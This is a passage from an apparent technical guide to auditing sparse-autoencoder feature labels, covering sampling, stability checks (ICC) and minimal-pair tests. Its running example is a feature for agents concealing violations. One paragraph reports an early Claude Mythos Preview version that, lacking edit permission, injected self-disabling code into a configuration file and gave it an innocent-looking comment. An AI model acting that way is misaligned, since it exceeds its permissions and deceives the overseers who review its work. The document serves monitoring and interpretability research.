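To make sure that clean-up steps appear among the examples, the auditor has to stratify the text by a property that separates these steps from concealment. The source of the text is such a property, so drawing examples separately from the web corpus and the agent's transcripts is enough.

The same idea works within a single corpus if it contains the rare text, as the web corpus does with its nine clean-up firings. Suppose those firings all come from scripts and logs, and the concealment passages all come from ordinary prose. If the auditor sorts the firings into these two groups and takes five from each, five of the ten examples are clean-up steps. A rough rule, such as whether the excerpt contains a shell command, may be enough to sort them. Sorting by language can also help. For the Gemma feature with 45 stored examples centred on "the", Liu and colleagues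 found that the missing tokens belonged to a pattern of location words that also covers French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. A few examples per language might have revealed the pattern, if the corpus had enough text in each.

The number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of strata. Eight kinds of text with five examples each require 40, and splitting each kind into quartiles, with five examples per quartile, would require 160. If the explainer can't handle that many, it can label each stratum separately and then compare the results. Marking each example's source in the prompt also helps, because the explainer can then write "hiding evidence in web text, routine file deletion in agent transcripts" instead of one vague phrase that covers both.

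Auditors who don't know which strata to use could derive them from the model's computation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues group a feature's examples by the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to each firing. An explainer describes each group, then combines the descriptions. If different contributors make the invented feature fire on concealment and on clean-up, this grouping could separate the two. But the method can only group the examples it has drawn, and it leaves out contributors that appear in too small a share of them. A random draw of 100 web firings would contain about one clean-up step, which the clustering would probably discard as noise.

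### Choosing non-activating examples

Text that doesn't activate a feature can also help to identify what the feature represents, and the auditor has to choose a sample of that text too. Suppose an explainer receives only ten clean-up steps. It might write "routine file operations", which also covers copying and renaming files. The invented feature doesn't fire on those, so including a few of them, labelled as non-activating, would point the explainer towards deletion. Ten random web pages wouldn't help it narrow the label, because they differ from the clean-up steps in almost every way.

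Similar examples don't always improve labels. Meissen and colleagues compared several kinds of negative example in the explainer's prompt and measured the F1 of the resulting labels with GPT-4.1.

| Negative examples in the prompt | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random images | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Most similar real images | 59.7% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
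| Generated images meant to lack only the concept | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Random negatives raised the score for faces and satellite images. The gain for tissue slides was smaller than the 0.9 points that the researchers could reliably detect. Similar real images made labels worse in all three cases, and the researchers suspect that real images which differ only in the relevant concept are rare. Generated images worked for faces, where a model can remove a pair of glasses and leave the rest of the image unchanged, but it is unclear what a picture of open water should look like without the water. File deletion is closer to the glasses case, because an auditor can take a transcript and replace the deletion with a copy. It is not yet known whether the result for faces carries over to text.

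Negative examples matter even more when testing a label. In 2023, researchers studying the Pythia models found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations by raw count, and section headings accounted for the rest.

Both results can be true. Suppose a million tokens include 1,000 from paper titles and 1,200 from section headings, and the neuron fires on all of these and no others. A test with the 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random others will contain about one heading token, so the neuron will look like an almost perfect title detector. In the full text, only 1,000 of its 2,200 activations, or 45%, are on titles.

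Paulo and colleagues note that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so random non-activating excerpts vary widely and rarely contain the token that activates the feature. A test that uses these excerpts can't show whether the feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures how much harder the test becomes with better negatives. The researchers took 100 random features from an SAE on each of eight models and tested their labels twice, once with random inactive excerpts as negatives and once with excerpts that activate a similar feature. When Qwen2.5 32B wrote the labels and a Mistral model tested them, the average area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 with random negatives and from 0.64 to 0.71 with the harder ones. The average drop of about 0.12 removes more than a third of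 the labels' advantage over guessing.

The format of negatives can also reveal that they are negatives, as it could in the GPT-2 items that Chen examined. Dugan and colleagues avoid this by picking a random token in each inactive document, then highlighting it and cropping the text around it as if it had the strongest activation.

Harder non-activating examples expose labels that are too broad, but they can't expose the error in the label "hiding evidence", which fails on clean-up steps. Those steps activate the feature, so no set of non-activating examples will contain them.

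### Examples that suggest a label and samples that measure it

The examples shown to the labelling model don't have to be representative, because the model uses them to suggest a good description. The auditor may pick them by hand, take half from a rare source or include extreme cases. To estimate how often the label is right, however, the auditor needs a sample in which each item's probability of selection is known.

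If the probabilities are known, inverse-probability weighting can correct for an uneven sample. Let πᵢ be the probability that item i enters the sample, and let yᵢ be 1 if it has the property of interest and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of such items in the population is

T̂ = Σᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sample. An item with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 items, since on average 99 others like it were left out. The method requires every item to have some chance of selection. A top-ten list violates this condition, because every other firing has a probability of zero, and no weighting can make up for that.

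The standard test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts shows both the value of weighting and its danger. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the invented feature's sensitivity on the web corpus, which is really 90%. The scorer accepts 99 of the 100 activating excerpts and, by mistake, one of the 100 silent ones. Without weights, it looks as if the feature fires on 99% of the passages that fit the label. But each activating excerpt stands for 909/100 = 9.09 excerpts in the corpus, and each silent one for 999,091/100 ≈ 9,991. The weighted estimate is

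(99 × 9.09) / (99 × 9.09 + 1 × 9,991) ≈ 8.3%.

The scorer's single mistake ruined the estimate because each silent excerpt carries so much weight. Without that mistake, the estimate would probably have been 100%, since a random sample of 100 silent excerpts will usually include none of the 100 concealment passages that the feature misses.

A better design puts likely misses in their own stratum. Suppose a keyword search finds 2,000 excerpts on which the feature is silent but which mention destroying or concealing things, and these include all 100 missed passages. If the auditor reads a random 200 of them, about ten will describe hiding evidence. Each represents ten in the corpus, which gives an estimate of 100 missed passages and a sensitivity of 900/1,000, or 90%. The sampled excerpts are also hard negatives, but they can support an estimate because the auditor drew them with a known probability.

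### Dividing a sample between strata

When the auditor samples each stratum at random, the weighted estimate takes a simpler form. Let Wₕ be the weight of stratum h, meaning its share of the population, and let p̂ₕ be the rate found in the sample from that stratum. The stratified estimator of the overall rate is

p̂ = Σₕ Wₕ p̂ₕ.

If pₕ is the true rate in stratum h, nₕ is the number of items sampled there and each sample is a small part of its stratum, the variance is

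Var(p̂) = Σₕ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ.

Suppose that 80% of a model's traffic resembles the web corpus and 20% consists of agent segments. The invented feature fires on 0.0909% of web excerpts and 1.809% of agent segments, so its overall firing rate is

0.8 × 0.0909% + 0.2 × 1.809% ≈ 0.43%.

An auditor who doesn't yet know the two firing rates has to estimate them from samples, and the precision of the result depends on how the auditor divides those samples. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the smallest variance for a fixed total n when every item costs the same:

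nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σₖ WₖSₖ, where Sₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)).

Sₕ is the standard deviation within the stratum, so the formula assigns more of the sample to strata that are large or varied. Sₕ is 0.0301 for web text and 0.1333 for agent segments. Multiplying by the traffic shares gives 0.0241 and 0.0267, so 47% of the sample should come from web text and 53% from agent segments, although agent segments are 20% of the traffic. For a sample of 10,000, the options compare as follows.

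| Division of the sample | Web | Agent | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.065 percentage points |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.051 percentage points |
| Neyman | 4,749 | 5,251 | 0.051 percentage points |

A proportional sample would need to be about 66% larger to match the precision of the Neyman sample. Dividing the sample equally among the strata is almost as good as Neyman allocation in this case, and it avoids the need for the rates that the auditor is trying to estimate. To use the Neyman formula in practice, the auditor starts with rough values from a small pilot sample. If the feature never fires on web text in the pilot, S is zero for that stratum and the formula assigns it no items, so every stratum needs a minimum number of items.

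The best division also depends on what the auditor wants to measure. Running the model is enough to show whether a feature fires, but someone has to read the text to check whether the label is true. To estimate the precision of the label "hiding evidence", the auditor would therefore read only text on which the feature fires. With this traffic, 17% of the firings come from web text, where the label is right 99% of the time, and 83% come from agent segments, where it is right 0.5% of the time. Overall precision is about 17%, and Neyman allocation would assign 22% of the readings to web firings and 78% to agent firings.

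If items in some strata take longer to read than others, the auditor divides each stratum's WₕSₕ by the square root of its reading time per item. When an agent segment takes four times as long to read as a web excerpt, the web share of the readings rises from 22% to 36%. All of these calculations assume that the auditor knows the traffic shares, but auditors often don't.

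## Checking a label against other corpora and fresh draws

Even careful sampling produces only one label from one set of examples. An auditor can test how much the label depends on those examples by repeating the process with different text, as the BERT study did by hand in 2021. Van der Ben and colleagues automated this for hundreds of SAE features in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026. They found that a feature's score in one run poorly predicted its score in the next.

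### Repeating the pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues used two SAEs trained on the Pile, one for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and one for Apertus-8B Instruct, a larger multilingual model from Switzerland. They took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each of four corpora: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code. For each corpus, Gemini Flash wrote a label for every feature based on up to ten of the sequences that activated it most strongly, then scored the label on text from the same corpus.

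A second experiment used a single corpus and repeated the process five times, each time drawing ten sequences at random from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly. The researchers also tried GPT-4o mini as the explainer and had each label reworded three times.

The researchers computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. Purity measures whether a feature's strongest activations are all on text that fits the label. The scorer rated how clearly each text expressed the label's concept, from 0 to 2, and the researchers dropped the texts rated 1. They ranked the rest by activation and computed the average precision. If the three strongest texts are a match, a miss and a match, and there are no other matches, precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so purity is their average, 0.83.

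### The intraclass correlation

To measure whether scores repeat, van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares the variance between features with the variance between one feature's scores in different runs. An ICC near 1 means that scores vary much more between features than between runs of the same feature. If the ICC is near 0, a feature's score in one run barely helps predict its score in another.

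Suppose four features have these invented scores in three corpora.

| Feature | Corpus A | Corpus B | Corpus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Between A and B, only features 3 and 4 change. The within-feature variance averages 0.01. The variance of the four features' averages is 0.06, and subtracting half of the within-feature variance (because there are two runs) leaves 0.055 for σ²_between. The ICC is 0.055/0.065, or 0.85. Between A and C, the same steps give an ICC of 0.0083/0.0583, or 0.14. All three corpora have the same mean, so comparing only the means would show no difference between the two cases.

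The researchers use this version of the ICC, the simplest, for repeated draws and a closely related version for the other comparisons. They treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

### Unstable features behind stable averages

The table shows the ICC for each score, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
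| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Every value in the first two rows is poor. Fuzzing is poor throughout, even when only the label's wording changes, so van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone.

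On Pythia, the mean detection score was 0.66 on the Pile, 0.67 on C4 and Wikipedia, and 0.69 on code. These averages hide most of the change in individual features, whose scores rose or fell from one corpus to another.

The choice of corpus also determined which features could be scored. Of 300 random candidates on Pythia, 258 fired strongly enough for a score on the Pile, 236 on C4, 223 on code and 215 on Wikipedia. Only 190 did so on all four. An auditor who used Wikipedia alone would have no label for 43 of the features that were active on the Pile.

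The researchers also compared lists of the ten best-scoring features. For two lists A and B of k features each, the Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

They divide J by the overlap expected from random lists, k/(2N − k), where N is the number of features under comparison. On simulation scores, the top tens from different corpora overlapped 0.68 times as much as random lists on Pythia and 0.97 times as much on Apertus. On detection scores, they overlapped 4.3 and 9.2 times as much as random lists, or about two shared features out of ten on Pythia and four on Apertus. But when only the draw of examples changed, the top tens for detection shared less than one feature on average. If an auditor picks the ten best-labelled features to monitor, a second run could therefore produce an almost entirely different ten.

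### Specialisation or noise

A feature can reasonably score differently on code and on Wikipedia, because it may have a clear use in one and fire on scattered text in the other. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but argue that it can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. Even the top-ten lists by simulation score from those two corpora overlapped less than random lists. The researchers had also expected average scores to differ more between dissimilar corpora, but the scores mostly did not.

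The Pile and C4 aren't interchangeable, because the Pile also contains code and scientific papers. The repeated draws are better evidence of noise, since they all come from one corpus and specialisation can't affect them. On Apertus, detection scores were less consistent between draws (0.07) than between corpora (0.41), though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the two experiments chose their examples differently. Still, with this much variation inside one corpus, the study can't show how much of the change between corpora is real.

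Small tests probably cause much of the noise. Detection used about ten activating and ten non-activating sequences per feature. Suppose the scorer accepts 30% of activating sequences and rejects all the others, for a true score of 0.65. In tests of this size, the measured score would vary with a standard deviation of

½ × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.07.

For Pythia, the standard deviation between features on the Pile was 0.086. If most features resembled this example, chance would account for about 70% of the variance between features, and the ICC could not be much above 0.3 even if every label were equally good on all text.

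The mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, although a mean over 239 features should vary by only about 0.02 by chance. The five means on Apertus were similar, from −0.13 to 0.46, and fell in the same order. Something common to all features must have shifted the scores in each draw, possibly a shared random seed that picked the same positions in every feature's ranking. A uniform shift would lower the ICC without changing the order of the features. But the top tens for simulation also overlapped no more than expected by chance, so a uniform shift can't fully explain the disagreement between draws.

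The corpora were also small, at 320,000 tokens each, about a thirtieth of the text that Paulo and colleagues used for labelling. On Pythia, 115 of the 258 features active on the Pile had fewer than ten activating sequences. Sequences of 32 tokens also leave out the longer context that some features depend on. An auditor with more text and larger tests might get considerably more stable scores.

### What happened to the labels themselves

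The ICC is calculated from scores, which can stay stable while the labels change. Feature 7223 in Pythia received a label about bacterial species on the Pile, one about diseases on Wikipedia and one about computer viruses on code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. The researchers suggest that the feature represents a broader idea of viruses or infection. If so, each label describes the feature's behavior on its own corpus well but leaves out part of what the feature does.

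Feature 2208, by contrast, received nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so the instability came from the simulation test.

Van der Ben and colleagues turned the labels into vectors and computed their cosine similarity. Labels from different corpora had an average similarity of 0.84 on Pythia and 0.82 on Apertus, compared with about 0.94 for rewordings of the same label. The measure barely separates good matches from bad ones. The labels for feature 4081 on Apertus had an average similarity of 0.81, even though they described titles and headings on the Pile, the ends of phrases on C4, passive constructions on Wikipedia and assembly code on GitHub. The researchers conclude that similar labels don't guarantee stable scores. The example also shows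 that labels with high cosine similarity can describe different things, so an auditor has to read them.

### Testing each label on the other corpus

This study scored each label only on the corpus it came from, so labels from the Pile were never tested on Wikipedia. An auditor needs to know how a label performs on text from other sources.

The explainer labels the invented feature "hiding evidence" from the web corpus and "routine file clean-up" from the agent's transcripts. With a perfect scorer, the balanced accuracies are as follows.

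| Label | Tested on the web corpus | Tested on the agent's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| "Hiding evidence" | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| "Routine file clean-up" | 0.50 | 0.996 |

If the auditor tests each label only on its own corpus, the feature scores 0.995 and 0.996 and looks very stable. The other two cells show that each label is useless on the other corpus. A label that covers both uses would score close to 1 in both columns.

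With four corpora, the full table needs 16 tests per feature instead of four. The auditor can save money by testing every label only on the audit population, since the conclusion is about that text. The number of test items also matters. With ten excerpts of each kind, a drop from 0.65 to 0.55 could easily be chance, but a drop from 0.995 to 0.50 could not.

### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a test called the Stability Check, which an auditor can run in four steps:

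1. Choose one part of the pipeline to vary. They recommend the draw of examples, because it is the cheapest to repeat and often the least stable.
2. Run the whole pipeline several times, changing only that part.
3. Compute the ICC for each score. If it is below 0.5, treat the scores as unreliable.
4. Compare the top-k lists from each pair of runs. If the overlap is less than twice what chance would produce, another run will probably select different features.

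They also ask researchers to report the corpus (its name, size and kind of text), the number of activating examples and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It makes sense for an audit to also report the scorer's name and version, the number of test items, and a list of features that never fired.

The researchers designed the check for comparing SAE designs and describe passing it as a minimum condition. The overlap threshold is particularly easy to meet. With 190 features and lists of ten, one shared feature gives an overlap of 1/19, which is 1.95 times chance. The result can also depend on the length of the list. For detection on Pythia, the overlap across corpora is 4.3 times chance with lists of ten, which passes, but 1.6 times chance with lists of 20, which fails.

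If the scores fail, the auditor can average them over several draws. When one draw has reliability R, the average of m independent draws has reliability

R_m = mR / (1 + (m − 1)R).

For detection on Pythia, R is 0.18, so averaging five draws would raise it to 0.52 and averaging 14 would raise it to 0.75. On Apertus, where R is 0.07, reaching 0.5 would take 14 draws. Averaging reduces random noise, but if all the draws come from web text, the average will be just as biased as a single draw.

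The ICC also depends on which features the auditor includes. If every feature scores between 0.95 and 0.97 in every run, the scores are excellent, but the ICC can be close to zero because the features barely differ. When an audit relies on only one or two features, as it often does, the auditor should look at their individual scores and labels from each run.

Retraining the SAE is another source of variation, which the check does not cover. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares features that reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start with features that don't. Those that reappeared were about 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect detection score. The others more often had labels about surface details such as capital letters and punctuation. An auditor with access to several SAEs for the same layer can check whether the feature behind an important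 finding appears in more than one.

### Why agreement between explainers is weak evidence

Another way to check a label is to have several language models label the same feature and see whether the labels agree. DECODE, the software that Kim and colleagues built for diagnosing bad labels, uses Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as explainers. It splits their labels into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings and computes a consensus score from 0 to 1. If each model writes one phrase, the score is 1 when all three phrases fall into the same group and 1/3 when only two do.

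The idea comes from research in which several people code the same interviews, and their agreement suggests that the coding is sound. This check works when the main risk is that one reader misunderstands the material. It can't detect missing material, because every reader reads the same incomplete set.

If three explainers receive the same ten random web examples of the invented feature, there is about a 90% chance that none of the examples is a clean-up step. In that case, all three explainers write "hiding evidence" and the consensus score is 1. If each explainer receives its own ten random examples, the chance that none of them receives a clean-up step is still 74%. Giving one explainer examples from the agent's transcripts would help more than adding two more explainers.

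All the examples Kim and colleagues used came from Neuronpedia, although the three models did not all receive the same input. The researchers recognise that consensus "may reflect shared biases" and therefore add three scores for each label. Those scores are also based on Neuronpedia's examples, and the scorer is Llama, which wrote one of the labels.

Results from van der Ben and colleagues support the same conclusion. When two explainers received the same ten sequences, the ICC for detection was 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus. When the explainer stayed the same and the corpus changed, the ICC was 0.15 on Pythia and 0.41 on Apertus. Part of that gap arises because changing the corpus also changes the test, but the results still suggest that agreement between explainers does not imply agreement between samples.

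Scorers can agree because they judge labels from the same text. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between label scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. That is evidence that the choice of scorer matters little in that setup, but both models judged labels from the same text.

Consensus is still useful for catching individual mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, categories that combined three experts' judgements had an average F1 of 0.62 against the researchers' reference answers, while each expert alone reached 0.37 to 0.41. Readers should look at the examples before the suggested labels so that the labels don't sway them. One expert who read the consensus phrases first later reversed three decisions. Another wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature fired, which would test the feature on text beyond the stored examples.

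### A control with random networks

A label can be accurate on several corpora and still give an auditor little information about what the model has learned. The experiment by Heap and colleagues on Pythia models with random weights is a useful control for this. Label scores differed clearly between trained and random models at 70 million parameters, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion the fuzzing scores overlapped.

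One feature from a randomised model, which had learned nothing about religion or anything else, fires on the word "Christian", both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in a passage about "Christian leaders". In a corpus of religious writing, an explainer would probably label the feature "Christianity", and the label would score well. A corpus with more fairy tales would reveal the mistake, because the feature would also fire on the writer's name.

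Heap and colleagues suggest a simple measure that helps to identify such features. Let p_t be the share of a feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t.

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if the feature fires on only one token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and good labels. In the random models, entropy stayed low, and features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor labels. A high label score therefore means more when the feature responds to many different words. When entropy is low, the auditor should look for the same word in another sense, though the label may still be right.

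The full control takes a lot of compute, because the auditor has to randomise a copy of the model and train a new SAE on it. Korznikov and colleagues kept the model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one test, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature fires. About 30% of the features still had labels that scored above 0.7. A score of 0.7 for a single feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found something meaningful.

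A low score is also ambiguous, because the explainer may have missed a clear pattern or there may have been no pattern to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that scores based on labels mix the quality of the label with the quality of the feature.

Some measures do separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests SAEs for image models by matching their features to concepts that people have marked in the images. The matching scores were much lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations. An auditor could do the same with transcripts. People who don't know where the feature fired would mark concealment and clean-up in a sample of segments, and the auditor would then compare their marks with the feature's activations.

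## Testing a label with purpose-written text and interventions

Testing a label on a second corpus can reveal an error only if that corpus contains text on which the label fails. An auditor can avoid relying on the corpus by writing the test text, or by changing a feature's activation and observing what the model does. These tests catch different errors, and the label "hiding evidence" would pass several of them.

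### Text written from the label

The simplest test is to give a language model only the label, ask it for text that should activate the feature, and check whether the feature fires. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEExplainer* for feature 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia's label describes coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. A sentence written from that label, about a button in an HTML template, produced an activation of zero. The researchers' own label names the Dart programming language and its core library. A sentence written from it produced an activation of 135.54, higher than the maximum of 80.589 in Neuronpedia's stored data.

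A feature of Llama 3.1 8B shows the same problem. GPT-5 had labelled it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. On a list of made-up film titles containing "Hates", its activation reached 12.44, about four times the stored maximum. "Hates" fits GPT-5's label, but the label is far too broad.

He et al. turn this test into a score called generative accuracy. A language model writes ten sentences from the label, and a sentence succeeds if its highest activation exceeds half of the feature's stored maximum. Across six layers in three models, Neuronpedia's default labels averaged between 16% and 38%, and its labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged between 19% and 56%. The threshold is strict, since a sentence that activates the feature at 40% of its maximum counts as a failure. An easier test requires only that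 five matching sentences activate the feature more on average than five neutral ones. Between 38% and 70% of the default labels passed it.

The invented feature fires on 90% of passages about hiding evidence, so about nine of ten sentences written from the label "hiding evidence" would activate it. Sentences written from the label "routine file clean-up" would activate it just as often. The test catches labels that are too broad, but it can't show what a narrow label leaves out, because the writer has no reason to produce text outside the label.

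Using this test to train an explainer could favour narrow labels. For each feature, He and colleagues generated six candidate labels, had a model write four texts from each, and trained the explainer to prefer the label whose text produced the highest activation. They found that selecting for strong activations tends to narrow a label's meaning. If concealment activated the invented feature slightly more than clean-up did, this training would favour "hiding evidence" over a label that covered both.

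### Text written from activating examples

When text written from a label fails to activate a feature, either the label is wrong or the feature responds unreliably to the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these causes by leaving out the label. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect 15 activating excerpts for a feature from 2 million tokens of text.
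2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the model on the new texts.
4. Compute the share on which the feature fires.

This share is the feature's sensitivity to text like its own examples, which may differ from its sensitivity to text that fits a label. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers believe some labels were too general.

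They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. To check whether the texts caused these failures, people compared 62 texts that had not activated the feature with real examples, without knowing which texts were generated. They rated 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. Even a good label on one of these features would mislead an auditor who took the feature's failure to fire as evidence that the concept was absent.

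Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, does not fire when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, fires instead.

These figures cover only common features that need little context. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples and features that often stopped firing when the excerpts were cut to about 20 tokens. Together, these rules removed 79% of features in the largest SAEs. If the invented web excerpts were 128 tokens long, as in this study, the invented feature would fire about 14 times in 2 million tokens, just too few to be included.

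The method also takes its starting examples from a corpus. If the auditor randomly draws 15 of the web passages on which the invented feature fires, there is an 86% chance that all of them are about hiding evidence. The new texts would then be about hiding evidence too. The feature would correctly receive a sensitivity of about 0.9, but the test would not show that it also fires on clean-up.

### Minimal pairs for the invented feature

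A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the property the label names. To test the label "hiding evidence", the auditor takes a real transcript in which the agent deletes a log file and writes two versions. In the first, an earlier tool output shows that the log records the agent opening a forbidden folder, and the agent decides to delete the log before a review. In the second, the log contains ordinary build messages and the task instructions say to delete it. Both versions have the same deletion command, formatting and length.

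The auditor then compares the feature's activation on the tokens of the deletion command in the two versions. These tokens are identical, but the activation also depends on the text before them, so a feature for concealment could fire in one version and not the other. The invented feature fires on 90% of both kinds of text. The probability that it fails to fire on the clean-up version in all three of three independent pairs is 0.1³, or 0.001, so three pairs will almost certainly expose the error.

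A pair like this can show that the label is wrong without suggesting a better one. Two more versions help distinguish concealment from the removal of traces.

| What the agent does | Prediction if the feature represents concealment | Prediction if it represents the removal of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a log to hide a violation | Fires | Fires |
| Deletes a build log as instructed | Silent | Fires |
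| Keeps the log but omits the violation from its report | Fires | Silent |
| Copies a build log as instructed | Silent | Silent |

Minimal pairs are much better at exposing a bad label than at confirming a good one. Suppose another feature fires on nine of the ten real cases of concealment and on none of the clean-up versions in 20 pairs. With 95% confidence, its firing rate on clean-up is below about 14%. But the transcripts contain 2,000 clean-up steps, so there could be about 280 false firings for nine true ones, a precision of 3%. To be confident that precision is at least 50%, the auditor would need to show that the firing rate is below 0.45%, which takes about 670 clean-up versions with no firings.

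A case from the tests of Claude Mythos Preview could serve as a template. Anthropic reports that an early version of the model, which lacked permission to edit some files, injected code into a configuration file to get round this and designed the code to disable itself after running. A comment in the code gave the plausible reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. A feature for strategic manipulation fired as the model ran the clean-up commands. An auditor could place the same commands after an authorised change to see whether the feature responds to concealment or to any code that cleans up after itself.

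Language models can help search for such counterexamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) first injects tokens into text to test whether particular words or short phrases explain a feature's activation. For features that these tokens don't explain, a language model proposes a hypothesis, writes two kinds of test case to challenge it, and revises it based on the measured activations. This process could correct the label "hiding evidence", but only if the test cases include a harmless deletion.

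### Bias in generated test text

Purpose-written tests reflect their writer's habits, as synthetic labelling text does. A language model asked for examples of hiding evidence may write about criminals burning documents, or have an agent announce that it must cover its tracks. The concealment in the configuration-file case was less obvious because the code came with an innocent explanation. A feature could fire on every explicit example and still miss concealment of that kind.

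Generated texts also resemble one another. Tian and colleagues found that 27.9% of pairs of generated texts shared a run of at least two tokens leading up to the expected activation, compared with 18.0% of pairs of real examples. Ten generated texts may therefore test fewer than ten different situations. Generated texts are also often only a sentence or two long, so they can't test how a feature behaves after thousands of tokens of tool output.

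Asking a language model for text without a concept is risky too, because the request puts the concept in the prompt. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) liken this to telling someone not to think about pink elephants, and take their comparison text from a natural dataset instead. They also warn that a language model may treat English as the default. When describing a feature that fires on a concept in English, it might mention only the concept, but mention the language too if the feature fired on the same concept in another language.

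Someone who hasn't seen the feature's activations should check that both versions in each minimal pair fit their descriptions and don't differ in any other obvious way. If every concealment version includes the word "secretly", the pairs may be testing for that word rather than for concealment.

### Four measures of a label

Puri and colleagues' FADE framework combines purpose-written text, natural text and interventions. Its four measures help distinguish a bad label from a bad feature.

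| Measure | What the test uses | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Text written from the label and random natural text | The label is too vague, or wrong |
| Responsiveness | Natural text that a language model rates for the concept | The concept doesn't reliably go with stronger activation |
| Purity | The same rated text | The feature also fires strongly on other things |
| Faithfulness | The model's output at different strengths of the feature | Changing the feature doesn't produce more of the concept |

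For clarity, let P be the probability that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random natural text. Then

clarity = |2P − 1|,

which is 0 if the label gives no advantage and 1 if it always does. For faithfulness, let R₀ be the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max the highest share at any tested strength. Then

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀),

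with negative values set to zero. If the share rises from 10% to at most 28%, for example, faithfulness is 0.18/0.90, or 0.2.

One of the researchers' examples is a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the label was close enough for a rater to match it to the feature's natural examples. Clarity was low because a writer given the word "belt" produces text about the wrong thing. The feature is coherent, and a more precise label would fix the problem.

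Low clarity combined with moderate to high responsiveness and purity seems to be common. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of such features among 1,000 chosen at random from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. On an SAE with about 16,000 features, Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43 for clarity and 0.60 for purity, while the researchers' own labels averaged 0.57 and 0.69. Better labels raised the scores, so the low scores were not entirely due to the features. However, the researchers had refined their prompts using FADE, which also produced these scores, so the comparison favours their labels.

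The four measures would still not expose the invented label on web text. Text written about hiding evidence activates the feature 90% of the time, while random web text almost never does, so P is about 0.9 and clarity is 0.8, well above the average for the public labels. Purity would also be high, because 99% of the feature's web firings fit the label. Purity would fall sharply on the agent's transcripts, but an auditor has to supply those. Puri and colleagues used the Pile as their natural text, which would probably have the same bias as the web corpus for this feature.

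### Describing what a feature does to the output

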